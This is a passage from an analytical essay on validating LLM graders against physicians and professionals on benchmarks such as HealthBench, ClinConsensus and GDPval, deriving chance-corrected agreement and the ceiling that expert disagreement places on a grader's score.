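| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main grader, agrees with the residents slightly more than the residents and senior physicians agree with each other (0.772), but it agrees with the senior physicians less than that. A study with only one of the groups could have found either result, depending on which group it used.

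GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, far fewer than either group of physicians. These rates and the macro F1 scores together show that in more than four in five of its disagreements with each group, the physicians accepted a criterion that GPT-5.1 rejected. A second physician would not usually differ so consistently in one direction, since the two groups' rates are only 3.3 points apart. Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 as the main grader partly because its strictness makes the benchmark's scores conservative, and partly because it had not been trained on their physicians' verdicts.

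The trained version of Qwen3-8B has the highest scores, well above the agreement between the groups. Its training used answers from 12 other models, so it had not seen the test answers before. However, the same physicians may have supplied verdicts for both training and the test, so the grader could have learned how these particular people read the criteria.

All three graders agreed more closely with the residents, but this does not show that models grade like junior doctors. Group 2 was slightly more lenient, so a strict grader like GPT-5.1 would agree with it less for that reason alone. The groups also differed in size and organisation, and different people checked each group's work. The trained grader's agreement may depend on which group supplied more of its training verdicts.

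Measuring the effect of seniority would require knowing how well residents agree with other residents, and senior physicians with other senior physicians, on the same answers. Experience would explain little of the disagreement between the groups if both figures were also about 0.77, but could explain a lot if both were 0.85. ClinConsensus has only one verdict per group on each criterion, so it can't provide either figure. The similar rates of "met" suggest that seniority had little effect on overall strictness, although the two groups could still have judged different criteria as met.

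The right-hand column of the table is the one to use if senior physicians' verdicts are more often correct. This assumption is plausible, especially for rare diseases, but judging whether an answer "clearly states" a follow-up plan may depend more on how a physician reads the answer than on clinical experience.

### A benchmark with much higher agreement

Physicians sometimes agree more than they do in HealthBench and ClinConsensus. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* introduces Med Evidence Bench, which links each criterion that makes a medical claim to a specific passage of medical evidence. Its three physician graders had an average macro F1 of 0.904 and an average kappa of 0.81. The automated grader scored 0.930.

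| Benchmark | Reference label for a physician's verdict | Physicians' macro F1 | Grader's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (replication) | One other physician's verdict | 0.681 | 0.707 |
| ClinConsensus | The other group's verdict | 0.772 | 0.738 and 0.779 (GPT-5.1) |
| Med Evidence Bench | Two other physicians' shared verdict, with a fourth settling splits | 0.904 | 0.930 |

Part of the gap between the benchmarks comes from the reference label, because a verdict shared by two physicians contains less random error than one physician's verdict. Med Evidence Bench also scored its grader against a slightly different label, the majority verdict of all three physicians. But the type of criterion matters within this benchmark too, where the method was the same throughout. Physicians averaged 0.962 when judging whether a response had done a clinical calculation correctly, and 0.801 when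 judging whether it had applied the evidence properly to the patient.

The grader scored higher than the physicians at five of the six stages of reasoning. The exception was the detection of critical errors, the stage where a weak grader would do the most harm. The grader scored 0.906 there and the physicians scored 0.930, but the grader's 95% interval, from 0.825 to 0.970, includes the physicians' average, so the difference may be due to chance.

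The designers also warn that the automated grader's lead at the two evidence stages does not show that automated grading is better. Many of the verdicts at those stages were ambiguous, and very few criteria were met at the stage of finding the relevant evidence. Every answer in the test also came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the ClinConsensus results suggest that agreement could differ for another model's answers.

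### Physicians as respondents

ClinConsensus also provides the second kind of baseline. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading Chinese hospitals to write their own answers to 285 random cases. Other physicians graded these answers against the same criteria they would use for a model. The answers met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria (33.96%), an average of 10.2 out of 30 per answer. The median was 9, and half of the answers met between 6 and 14 criteria.

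The designers used the average to set a threshold. A response that meets fewer than ten criteria gets no credit in the benchmark's main score. Because the median was nine, at least half of the physicians' answers would get no credit.

The 11 models in the main evaluation met between 39.6% and 52.1% of criteria. GPT-5.1 graded their answers, and it is much stricter than the physicians who graded their colleagues, so the gap between models and physicians would probably be wider if the same graders scored both. The designers had also removed cases on which three earlier models scored above 50%, which would tend to lower the models' results more than the physicians'.

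Disagreement between graders can't explain a score as low as 34%. If the physicians' answers really met 90% of the criteria, and each grader independently gave the wrong verdict 13% of the time, two graders would disagree about as often as the two groups in ClinConsensus did. They would still mark about 80% of the criteria as met.

A better explanation is that the physicians who wrote the criteria and those who wrote the answers had different ideas of what an answer should contain. The rubric writers aimed for full coverage. After a pilot, they settled on 30 criteria per case because shorter lists missed important content and longer ones included minor details. Writing a case and its rubric took 8 to 16 hours. A physician answering a patient's question has other priorities, such as picking the two or three things the patient most needs to know.

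Some criteria also suit software better than a doctor. The criteria draw on a bank of 73 general requirements, most of them phrased as questions about "the system", such as whether it reminds users not to share identifiable health information or explains how to use public health insurance. Not every case used the whole bank, but a physician could leave out either point without giving worse medical advice.

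Brevity may account for part of the gap. Med Evidence Bench asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same scenarios, and scores rose with length for both. ClinConsensus provides weaker evidence. Across all the models' answers, length had almost no correlation with the main score (0.06), though the correlation rose to 0.21 after controlling for the model and the case. Physicians may also have left some advice implicit, as Claude did in the diabetes case, or forgotten things they would agree belong in the answer. The 34% may therefore reflect both disagreements about content and omissions that the physicians would want to correct.

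Agreement between graders doesn't show how much physicians disagree about what a good answer should contain, because graders are given the criteria. HealthBench's grader baseline is especially unlikely to reflect such disagreement. It uses the 34 consensus criteria, which, according to Inspect Evals, describe behaviours that physicians had already strongly agreed were important. Most of the full benchmark's criteria apply to only one conversation, and answers score very differently on these than on the consensus criteria. When Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI summaries, the summaries met 91% of the consensus criteria for accuracy and completeness, but only 43% of the criteria written for a particular question.

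In the same study, 89% of the accuracy points that Google's summaries lost were for missing content and 11% were for errors, which shows that a text can score poorly without containing many mistakes. No such breakdown exists for the physicians' answers in ClinConsensus, but a similar pattern would fit the idea that the physicians gave shorter, more selective advice.

HealthBench's own respondent baseline, which Inspect Evals reproduces from OpenAI's results, compares physicians with different amounts of AI help:

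| Who wrote the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
| Physicians with access to models from September 2024 | 0.31 |
| Physicians with access to models from April 2025 | 0.48 |
| Models from April 2025 alone | 0.49 |

These scores are shares of the available points after deductions, so 0.13 is not comparable with the 34% of criteria met in ClinConsensus. Physicians who used the April 2025 models only matched the models' own score. One possible reason is that they had nothing useful to add. Another is that they made changes that earned no points under the rubrics, such as cutting a long answer down to what the patient needed.

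The Decoder's headline that OpenAI's models "outperform doctors" on HealthBench refers to this kind of comparison, which shows that the models' answers meet more of the rubrics' criteria. Whether those answers would also be better for patients depends partly on whether the criteria are the right ones, and the physicians' low scores are a reason to check that.

One way to check would be to have a second physician write a rubric for the same case without seeing the first, then count how many requirements the two share. Another would be to show physicians the criteria their answers missed and ask which they would now add. If they accepted most of them, the low scores would mainly reflect haste or forgetfulness. If they rejected most of them, the rubric would represent one physician's view of a good answer, and a model could score higher by following that view more closely without giving advice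 that other physicians would consider better.

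## Agreement among professionals in GDPval

GDPval's graders decide for themselves what makes a deliverable good, so their agreement also depends on how similar their standards are. On OpenAI's measure, agreement was 70.8% between professionals and 65.7% between the automated grader and professionals. Both figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the measure gives partial credit for some disagreements and the models lost most of their comparisons.

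### How the professionals grade

OpenAI released 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation, as a "gold subset". Each task has one deliverable by a human professional, and the work takes a professional nearly seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three graders judged each output, which gave nine verdicts per model on every task. All nine compare the model's output with the same human deliverable, so an unusually good or poor deliverable shifts them all. The human standard for each occupation consists of five deliverables.

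Unqualified graders probably don't explain the disagreement. Experts needed at least four years of full-time work in the occupation, and graders also had to complete a questionnaire specific to it, according to the revised version of the paper that Patwardhan and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. About one applicant in ten was accepted.

Unclear tasks can't explain much of the disagreement either. The graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified. When three people grade an output, the average disagreement between pairs can't exceed two-thirds. Even if graders disagreed as much as possible on every underspecified task, that would account for only about 5.5 of the 29.2 points by which experts fell short of full agreement.

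### The agreement formula

Each verdict becomes a score: 1 if the expert prefers the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the expert prefers the human's. The agreement between two experts on one output is:

A = 1 − |H1 − H2|

where H1 and H2 are their scores. Experts who give the same verdict score 1, those who pick opposite winners score 0, and a tie against a win or a loss scores 0.5. With three experts there are three pairs, and Patwardhan and colleagues average over them. They then average over all of a model's outputs. For the automated grader, they use the same formula with the grader's score in place of one expert's.

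The 70.8% figure can be higher than the share of pairs in which experts gave the same verdict, because a tie paired with a non-tie gets half credit. If each expert calls a tie 10% of the time, at most 20% of pairs combine a tie with a non-tie, and those pairs account for at most 10 of the 29.2 points of disagreement. The rest must come from experts who picked opposite winners, which would be between 19% and 29% of pairs.

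The three experts were also unanimous on at most 56% of outputs, assuming that each output had all three grades. When they were not unanimous, the average agreement over the three pairs was still at least one-third, so a larger share of unanimous outputs would have raised the overall average above 70.8%.

The same paper contains a rough check on these numbers. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the occupation to rate how badly GPT-5 had failed on a sample of tasks it had lost. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. This is consistent with the range of 19% to 29% for opposite winners, which implies that a second expert would reverse a loss 19% to 29% of the time if models lose half of their comparisons. The new experts knew that a colleague had preferred the human's work, which may have made some of them reluctant to disagree.

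The same exercise suggests that many of the comparisons were close. GPT-5's work was rated bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and acceptable but weaker than the human's roughly half the time. Disagreeing about which of two usable reports is better is different from disagreeing about whether a report is dangerous, but the formula treats both alike.

### What 71% is worth

Two graders who picked "better", "as good as" or "worse" at random, with equal probability, would average 55.6% agreement under this formula. Of the nine possible pairs of verdicts, three match and score 1, four combine "as good as" with "better" or "worse" and score 0.5, and two are opposites and score 0, for an average of 5/9.

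A grader that always answers "tie" scores at least 50%, because a tie is at most half a point from any verdict. Its exact score is 50% plus half of the experts' tie rate.

Real experts do not use the three verdicts equally often, so chance agreement depends on their rates. If the model wins a share *w* of comparisons, ties *t* and loses *l*, two unrelated verdicts drawn at those rates agree on average:

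Ae = 1 − [2wl + t(1 − t)]

With 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses, chance agreement is 1 − (0.40 + 0.09), or 51%. The experts' 70.8% agreement is 19.8 points above chance out of a possible 49, so their chance-corrected agreement is about 0.40. If the automated grader uses the three verdicts at the same rates, its 65.7% agreement corresponds to 0.30.

These rates are only an illustration, and they give the experts a fairly high kappa. OpenAI's leaderboard gives GPT-5 at low reasoning effort 31.9% wins and 2.7% ties. At those rates, chance agreement rises to about 56%, and the same two agreement figures correspond to kappas of 0.34 for the experts and 0.23 for the grader. Calculating a precise value would require the rates for every model. Still, the experts' range of 0.34 to 0.40 is close to the kappa of about 0.365 for HealthBench's physicians, who did very different work.

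Correcting for chance changes the comparison between the grader and the experts more than it changes either figure alone. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the experts, meaning five percentage points. The grader's 65.7% agreement is about 93% of the experts' 70.8%. After the correction, the grader's agreement beyond chance is only about 74% of the experts' with the illustrative rates and 66% with GPT-5's.

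The paper lacks a useful comparison with a grader that always prefers the human's work. Such a grader's rate of agreement with experts would equal the share of comparisons that the model loses plus half the share of ties. Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result of the seven models, which also included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

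These figures imply that a grader that always preferred the human's work would score at least 62% on average across the seven models, for any tie rate up to 10%. The automated grader's lead over this rule is therefore at most about three and a half points, assuming that its 65.7% covers the same models in equal proportion. The rule would be useless in practice because it gives every model a win rate of zero, so a raw agreement of 66% is little evidence that a grader can tell good work from bad.

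### Why agreement is highest for weak models

Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most, both with each other and with the grader, when judging the least capable models. They explain that weak work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and less likely to win. That is probably true, but the formula would produce much of the pattern even if experts were no better at judging weak work.

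Consider a model whose work experts prefer in 10% of cases and rate as equal in 5%. Always preferring the human would then score 85% + 2.5%, or 87.5%. The table compares this model with one near parity and with one that usually beats the human:

| Experts' verdicts on the model (win / tie / loss) | Agreement by chance | Always "human better" | Always "tie" | Always "model better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
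| 10% / 5% / 85% | 78% | 87.5% | 52.5% | 12.5% |
| 40% / 10% / 50% | 51% | 55% | 55% | 45% |
| 70% / 4% / 26% | 60% | 28% | 52% | 72% |

If experts agreed 85% of the time about the weak model, their chance-corrected agreement would be only 0.31, because chance agreement for that model is 78%. That is lower than the 0.40 for the model near parity, even though 85% is much higher than 70.8%.

The bottom row is closer to current models' results. In the updated results on Patwardhan and colleagues' ICLR poster, the best model wins or ties about 74% of comparisons with professionals. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, lists 84.9% as OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. For such a model, a grader could agree with experts about 80% of the time by always choosing the AI's work.

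The 70.8% agreement between experts should not serve as a fixed standard for later graders. It comes from seven models from 2025 or earlier, all of which lost more than half of their comparisons. As models come to win far more than half, raw agreement between experts should rise again for the same reason it was high for GPT-4o, and a new grader could exceed 70.8% without judging any better than the old one. A fair test would measure the experts' agreement again on the new models' work and report the score of the best constant verdict next to it.

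### Kappa and ordered verdicts

Patwardhan and colleagues did not use the standard agreement statistics (Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha). They write that these are "less directly applicable" because the graders' scores are ordinal. The revised version of the paper repeats that sentence.

This point is fair for the basic forms of the two kappas, but weighted kappa and alpha with an ordinal distance can handle ordered verdicts.

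In fact, OpenAI's formula is already half of a weighted kappa. With linear weights, the distance between two verdicts is |H1 − H2|, so the average observed distance is 1 − 0.708, or 0.292. Dividing by the distance expected at chance gives:

κw = 1 − 0.292 / 0.49 = 0.40

This is the chance-corrected value calculated above. The only extra information it requires is how often experts chose each verdict, which OpenAI needs anyway to calculate win rates.

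There is a reasonable case for also reporting the raw figure, since a low kappa for GPT-4o would partly reflect how rarely it won.

Correcting for chance greatly changes how GDPval's grader compares with the one in *MKA*. *MKA* applies GDPval's agreement formula to pass-or-fail criteria, where it reduces to ordinary percent agreement, and also reports chance agreement (57.6%) and kappa. Its grader agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time, reported as 96.4% of the human "ceiling". GDPval's grader reaches a similar share of its own human figure, about 93%, but chance-corrected agreement is 0.91 for MKA's grader and roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for GDPval's.

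### The automated grader's limits

OpenAI built the grader on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. It receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and, according to the revised paper, a rubric. Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, a professional from the occupation reviewed them, and a model helped refine them. By contrast, the paper describes the human graders as ranking deliverables from the request and its files. A good rubric could bring the grader closer to a typical expert's view than an expert working without one, so the 65.7% measures the grader and its rubrics together.

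The figure also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often could not grade or was likely to grade unreliably. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python, lacks some fonts, has difficulty transcribing speech and handles other audio poorly. Leaving these tasks out has little effect on the average. If the grader had called a tie on every one of them, it would have scored at least 50% on them, and its overall agreement would have been no lower than 64.8%.

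The exclusions affect some occupations more than the task set as a whole. Software developers have five tasks, and three are excluded because they require other programming languages. The overall agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the grader judges software.

Patwardhan and colleagues computed the confidence intervals by resampling the grades within each output while keeping the outputs fixed. The intervals therefore show how much the result might vary with other grades of the same work, but not how much it might vary with another 220 tasks. Variation across tasks matters more to someone who wants to use the grader on new work.

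The grader's most serious limitation is that it agreed less with experts when judging the work of capable OpenAI models. Its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other when it judged models from other companies. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that language models often favour their own answers, citing a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng.

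Agreement falls for any model near parity, so low agreement on a strong model is not suspicious by itself. But Claude Opus 4.1 was closer to parity than any OpenAI model in the study. If closeness to parity were the whole explanation, agreement should have been at least as low for Claude. Favouritism is a more plausible explanation, although a lower agreement rate does not show whether the grader's extra errors helped or hurt OpenAI's models.

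An independent run suggests that OpenAI's automated grader is more lenient than the experts. Inspect Evals has a version of GDPval, and its developers ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and sent the results to the grader, which gave them an average score of 47.3%, plus or minus 6.2 points. That is 14 points higher than the experts' results on OpenAI's leaderboard, which were 31.9% wins and 34.6% wins plus ties, or about 33% if a tie counts as half a win.

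This test is inconclusive because no expert graded the deliverables from the independent run. GPT-5 had different tools in that run and may have produced better work. The run also included tasks that OpenAI considers ungradable, since 219 of the 220 received grades. Those tasks would explain only about five and a half of the 14 points, even if the grader had wrongly preferred GPT-5 on all 12 of them. Professionals could settle the question by grading the same 219 deliverables.

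If the grader does favour OpenAI's models, that bias matters more than the five-point gap in agreement. Random disagreement tends to average out over many tasks, but a consistent preference for one company's work stays in the final score.

### Later graders and re-grading in 2026

The ICLR version of the paper added details about recruitment and rubrics but kept the agreement figures of 70.8% and 65.7%. Other organisations that publish GDPval results have not necessarily checked them. For example, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes its numbers from the public leaderboard, so its page is not independent evidence about the grading.

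Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the 220 public tasks and does its own grading, in which language models compare two AI systems' deliverables without knowing which system made them. It uses the results to calculate Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one system beats the other. *GDPval-AA v2*, a secondary source from systems-analysis.ru, reports that the company began with Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge and switched to a rotating panel of three models on June 15, 2026.

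A panel with models from several developers should reduce the effect of any one judge's bias toward its own output. It would not remove biases that the judges share, such as one toward long, heavily formatted documents.

Model judges may rate AI work more highly than professionals do. When the panel started, human deliverables had a rating of about 1000 and GPT-5.5 had 1531. Under the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5 would win about 95% of comparisons with a professional's work, while OpenAI's own GDPval figure for it was 84.9%. This is weak evidence because both numbers come from secondary sites and the two organisations ran the model under different conditions. Elo ratings also predict results between opponents whose work may rarely have been compared directly.

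The current version no longer uses human work as its reference point. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the scale by giving one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1600. The top three models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in November 2026 had ratings of 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with an interval of about 26 points either way. The intervals show how precisely the company has estimated the panel's preferences. They would be just as narrow if professionals consistently preferred a different model, and the leaderboard doesn't include the panel's rate of agreement with professionals, which would reveal this.

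A benchmark from another group includes such a comparison, and its result is similar to GDPval's. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the automated and human scores for a business case were within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of cases, while two human scores were that close in 46.7%. The paper concludes that the automated grader comes close to the level of agreement among people, but that level is below half, and on one case the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. To judge how good 40% is, a reader would also need to know how often two scores from unrelated cases fall within ten points, which depends on how widely the scores are spread.

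## When agreement between experts is an upper limit

Disagreement between experts limits the score a grader can get, but the limit is never below the experts' own rate of agreement. Agreement between GDPval's professionals was 70.8%. A grader that always gave the verdict most professionals favour would score at least that much, and probably more, because any single professional is sometimes in the minority. On HealthBench, the limit could be almost ten points higher than the experts' rate of agreement.

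### From a limit on measurement to a limit on machines

The claim that human agreement sets an upper limit comes from language processing, where programs learn to label text from examples that people (annotators) have already labelled. Early versions of the claim were about measurement. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) assumed that unreliable human judgments limit how well anyone can measure a program that works out which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intends.

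Other researchers made a stronger claim, that agreement between annotators limits how accurate a program can be. Boguslav and Cohen (2017) collected six statements of this claim in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*. According to one, agreement gives "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier", meaning any program that sorts items into categories.

Ngai and Yarowsky, in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, applied the idea to training. Seven students marked noun phrases in newspaper sentences, and their F1 scores against an expert-made reference ranged from 83.9 to 92.9. Ngai and Yarowsky treated each student's score as an effective upper bound for any program trained on that student's labels, and the trained programs came close to it. A program could still exceed this bound, because training on thousands of labels can average out a student's random slips,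 though the program will probably learn any mistake the student makes consistently.

In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) tested their main hypothesis, that agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on a classifier's performance. They had 83 people label more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive, and trained classifiers on increasing portions of the labels. The Polish classifier stopped improving at about 150,000 tweets, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.536, just below the annotators' 0.571. They took this as evidence that the classifier was approaching its limit.

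Mozetič and colleagues' data include exceptions to this limit. The Bulgarian classifier peaked at 0.378, above the annotators' 0.367, and the German classifier beat the annotators' 0.344 even with little training data. They respond that agreement below about 0.4 is too low to indicate how hard a task is. That may be true, but it excludes the cases most likely to contradict their hypothesis. Another possible explanation for the Polish plateau is that five of the six classifiers they tested were variants of a single method.

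Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim that agreement between annotators is an upper limit on a system's score. With help from a professional literature search service, they found no paper that established it. They found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Some of these counterexamples may be weaker than they look. For example, a study of deception in court testimony reports the annotators' agreement partly as a kappa of 0.01 to 0.20, which can't be compared directly with a system's F1 score or accuracy. A kappa of 0.20 corresponds to a macro F1 of 0.60.

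### Why a grader can beat the experts' agreement

A short derivation settles the question without any counterexamples. Take one response and one criterion, and let *q* be the share of all qualified experts who would say "met". If two of them judge independently, both say "met" with probability *q*² and both say "not met" with probability (1 − *q*)². Therefore:

agreement between two experts = q² + (1 − q)²

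A grader has to choose one verdict. If it says "met", it agrees with a randomly chosen expert with probability *q*, and if it says "not met", with probability 1 − *q*. The best possible grader chooses whichever is larger:

agreement of the best grader with one expert = max(q, 1 − q)

To compare the two, let *m* be the share of experts in the majority, so that 1 − *m* is no larger than *m*. Then:

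m² + (1 − m)² = m × m + (1 − m) × (1 − m) ≤ m × m + (1 − m) × m = m

The left side is the experts' agreement and the right side is the best grader's. Since the inequality holds for every item, it also holds for the average over a benchmark.

| Experts who give the majority verdict | Two experts agree | Best grader agrees with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
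| 100% | 100% | 100% |

On an item where a share *m* of the experts gives the majority verdict, the best grader's lead over a second expert is (1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1). The lead is zero when the experts are unanimous or evenly divided, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when they split three to one. The best grader leads because it always gives the majority verdict, while a second expert sometimes gives the minority one.

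The simulations by Richie and colleagues match these formulas. In their first experiment, two simulated annotators judged items with a single numerical feature, and the probability of a positive label rose smoothly with that feature. Richie and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of the annotators' labels and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The formulas give 67.5% and 58.7% agreement. F1 should be close to raw agreement here because the two labels were equally common.

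The annotators in that experiment followed the same rule and differed only by chance, so the result also applies to one expert who labels everything twice. A grader can agree with her labels more often than her two sets of labels agree with each other.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made one annotator stricter than the other, varied how random their judgments were, and hid from the model a feature that the annotators used. They also tested models that made random errors. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked the hidden feature, and in seven it also made random errors. A real grader may also lack information that the annotators used, for example if it can't open an audio file or see a patient's scan.

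Differences in strictness between annotators widened the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. This could explain the result on the German tweets. Two people labelled more than 90% of them, and one was less consistent, with an alpha of 0.590 when labelling the same tweets twice, compared with 0.760 for the other.

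### The ceiling on HealthBench

Physicians agreed on about 77.5% of HealthBench's cases. This average doesn't determine the upper limit, because different patterns of agreement across cases can produce the same figure.

The lowest possible ceiling is 77.5% itself, which would occur if physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the other 55%. On both kinds of case, no grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other.

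The highest possible ceiling would occur if every case were divided in the same proportion. Solving *m*² + (1 − *m*)² = *A* for the majority share gives:

m = [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

If every case were equally contentious, *A* = 0.775 would mean a majority of 87.1% on each, and a grader that always sided with the majority would score 87.1%. This is the highest ceiling possible at that average agreement, because the best grader's score rises more slowly as agreement increases. If some cases were more contentious and others less so, with the same average agreement, the best grader would lose more on the first group than it gained on the second.

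Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, derived the same inequality while studying a rule that gives each new case the label of the most similar past case. With unlimited data, the most similar case is practically identical to the new one, so its label works like a second opinion on the same item. They showed that if the best possible rule has an error rate of *R*, this rule's error rate is between *R* and 2*R*(1 − *R*). Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, extended the result to every distribution of the data. Substituting the HealthBench physicians' 22.5% disagreement for the rule's error rate gives an *R* of at least 12.9%. A perfect predictor of the majority could therefore eliminate at most a little under half of the disagreement.

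The true ceiling is probably well inside the range of 77.5% to 87.1%. Since 77.0% of verdicts are "met", a ceiling of 77.5% would mean that every physician would mark "not met" in only about 0.5% of cases, which is unlikely. A ceiling of 87.1% is also unlikely because every case would have to be equally contentious, and even the average rate of disagreement varies considerably between themes.

The same bounds apply to GDPval's ceiling because its agreement formula averages the experts' agreement on two yes-or-no questions: whether the model's work is at least as good as the human's, and whether it is strictly better. Professionals agreed 70.8% of the time, so the ceiling is between 70.8% and 82.2%. OpenAI's grader scored 65.7%, which could be more than 16 points below the best possible score.

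HealthBench scores its grader by macro F1, which has a different ceiling. The physicians' macro F1 against each other is about 0.68, and the ceiling is between that and about 0.80. The lower limit holds because a grader could return "not met" as often as physicians do, but only on the cases where physicians give that verdict most often, and it would then score at least as well as a physician. The upper limit assumes that the cases fall into two groups and that physicians split in the same proportion on every case within a group.

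A grader can exceed physicians' macro F1 even when it can't exceed their raw agreement. Suppose again that physicians are evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. A grader that marks every evenly divided case "not met" has the same 77.5% raw agreement as a physician but a higher macro F1, 0.75. It scores higher because it gives the rarer verdict more often, which raises macro F1, and it needs no information that the physicians lack.

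If the upper limit is near the bottom of the range, Borgohain and Mariathas may be right that disagreement between experts limits GPT-4.1's score of 0.709. If the limit is nearer 0.80, a better grader could score up to 0.09 higher.

### What a third physician adds

Two verdicts per case aren't enough to locate the ceiling within its range. They show how often both physicians say "met", how often both say "not met" and how often they split. A researcher can calculate the average of *q* and the average of *q*² from these frequencies, but the ceiling depends on the full distribution of *q* across cases. A split between two physicians might come from a case that divides the whole profession evenly or from one where a lone dissenter happened to be chosen.

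Adding a third physician to measure how often all three agree gives no information beyond how often pairs agree. Three physicians are unanimous with probability *q*³ + (1 − *q*)³, which equals 1 − 3*q*(1 − *q*), so the share of cases that are not unanimous is always one and a half times the rate at which pairs disagree. For HealthBench, 66.25% of cases would be unanimous whatever the ceiling.

The new information is in the direction of the two-to-one splits:

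| | Cases unanimous or evenly divided | Every case divided alike |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two physicians | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Ceiling for a grader | 77.5% | 87.1% |
| All three physicians agree | 66.25% | 66.25% |
| Two say "met", one says "not met" | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| One says "met", two say "not met" | 16.9% | 7.8% |

If the dissenter usually says "not met", most physicians would pass many of the cases they disagree on, and a grader can score higher by passing those cases too.

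With a third verdict, researchers can also test the ceiling directly. They can combine two physicians' verdicts into a simple grader that returns "not met" only when both physicians did, then score it against the third. The grader would agree with the third physician 77.5% of the time if physicians were either unanimous or evenly split on each case, and 83.6% if they were split in the same proportion on every case. The ceiling could not be lower than the grader's score on real cases, because this grader would have reached it. About 1,700 cases in the HealthBench file have three or more verdicts, enough for a rough estimate if those cases resemble the rest.

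On some benchmarks, even three experts would not be enough. If "met" and "not met" are equally common and cases lean towards each in the same way, the two kinds of two-to-one split are equally frequent whatever the ceiling is, so researchers would need a fourth verdict. In general, each additional expert narrows the range of possible ceilings, but no fixed number of experts determines the ceiling exactly.

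### When a correct answer exists

Nothing in the derivation requires a correct verdict. Adding one makes it possible to ask how agreement relates to accuracy.

Suppose each item has two possible verdicts, one of them correct, and each expert gives the correct one with probability *c*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)². A perfect grader agrees with an expert only when the expert is right, so they agree with probability *c*. If experts are right 90% of the time, they agree with each other on 82% of items and with a perfect grader on 90%.

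Under this model, HealthBench's 77.5% agreement would mean that physicians are right 87.1% of the time, and a perfect grader would agree with them equally often. The equation has a second solution, in which physicians are right only 12.9% of the time. Agreement alone can't rule that out, so researchers have to assume that experts are right more often than not.

Experts may also differ in accuracy, and here a third expert is more useful. If A₁₂ is the agreement between the first and second expert, and so on for the other pairs, then the first expert's accuracy c₁ satisfies:

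(2c₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Researchers can estimate how accurate each expert is without knowing the correct answers, provided that the experts' errors are independent and each expert is equally accurate on both kinds of item. For example, if the first expert agrees with the second on 86% of items and with the third on 77%, while the second and third agree on 74%, then the first expert is 95% accurate, the second 90% and the third 80%.

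Independent errors also make the grader's score easier to interpret. If the grader is right with probability *g*, it agrees with an expert with probability *gc* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *c*). This is never more than *g* if the grader is right at least half the time, so agreement understates the grader's accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* develops a related, more general idea, treating accuracy against pooled human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. In the simple model, if the experts are equally accurate and better than chance, a grader that agrees with them more than they agree with each other must be more accurate than they are.

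These conclusions fail if experts make the same mistakes. Suppose all the experts have learned an outdated rule that gives the wrong verdict on 10% of items. Each expert also departs from what she was taught, at random, on 5% of all items.

| Grader | Agreement with one expert |
|---|---|
| Another expert | 90.5% |
| A grader that is always correct | 86% |
| A grader that always follows what the experts were taught | 95% |

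A perfect grader still agrees with an expert as often as the expert is right, which is now 86% of the time. But the experts now agree with each other more often than they are right, so the perfect grader scores lower than a typical expert. The highest-scoring grader applies the outdated rule every time. With these numbers, the perfect grader scores lower than a typical expert once the outdated rule affects more than 5% of items.

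The ceiling in this example is 95%, as the derivation predicts, because the derivation is about agreement with experts, not correctness.

### Correlations and noise ceilings

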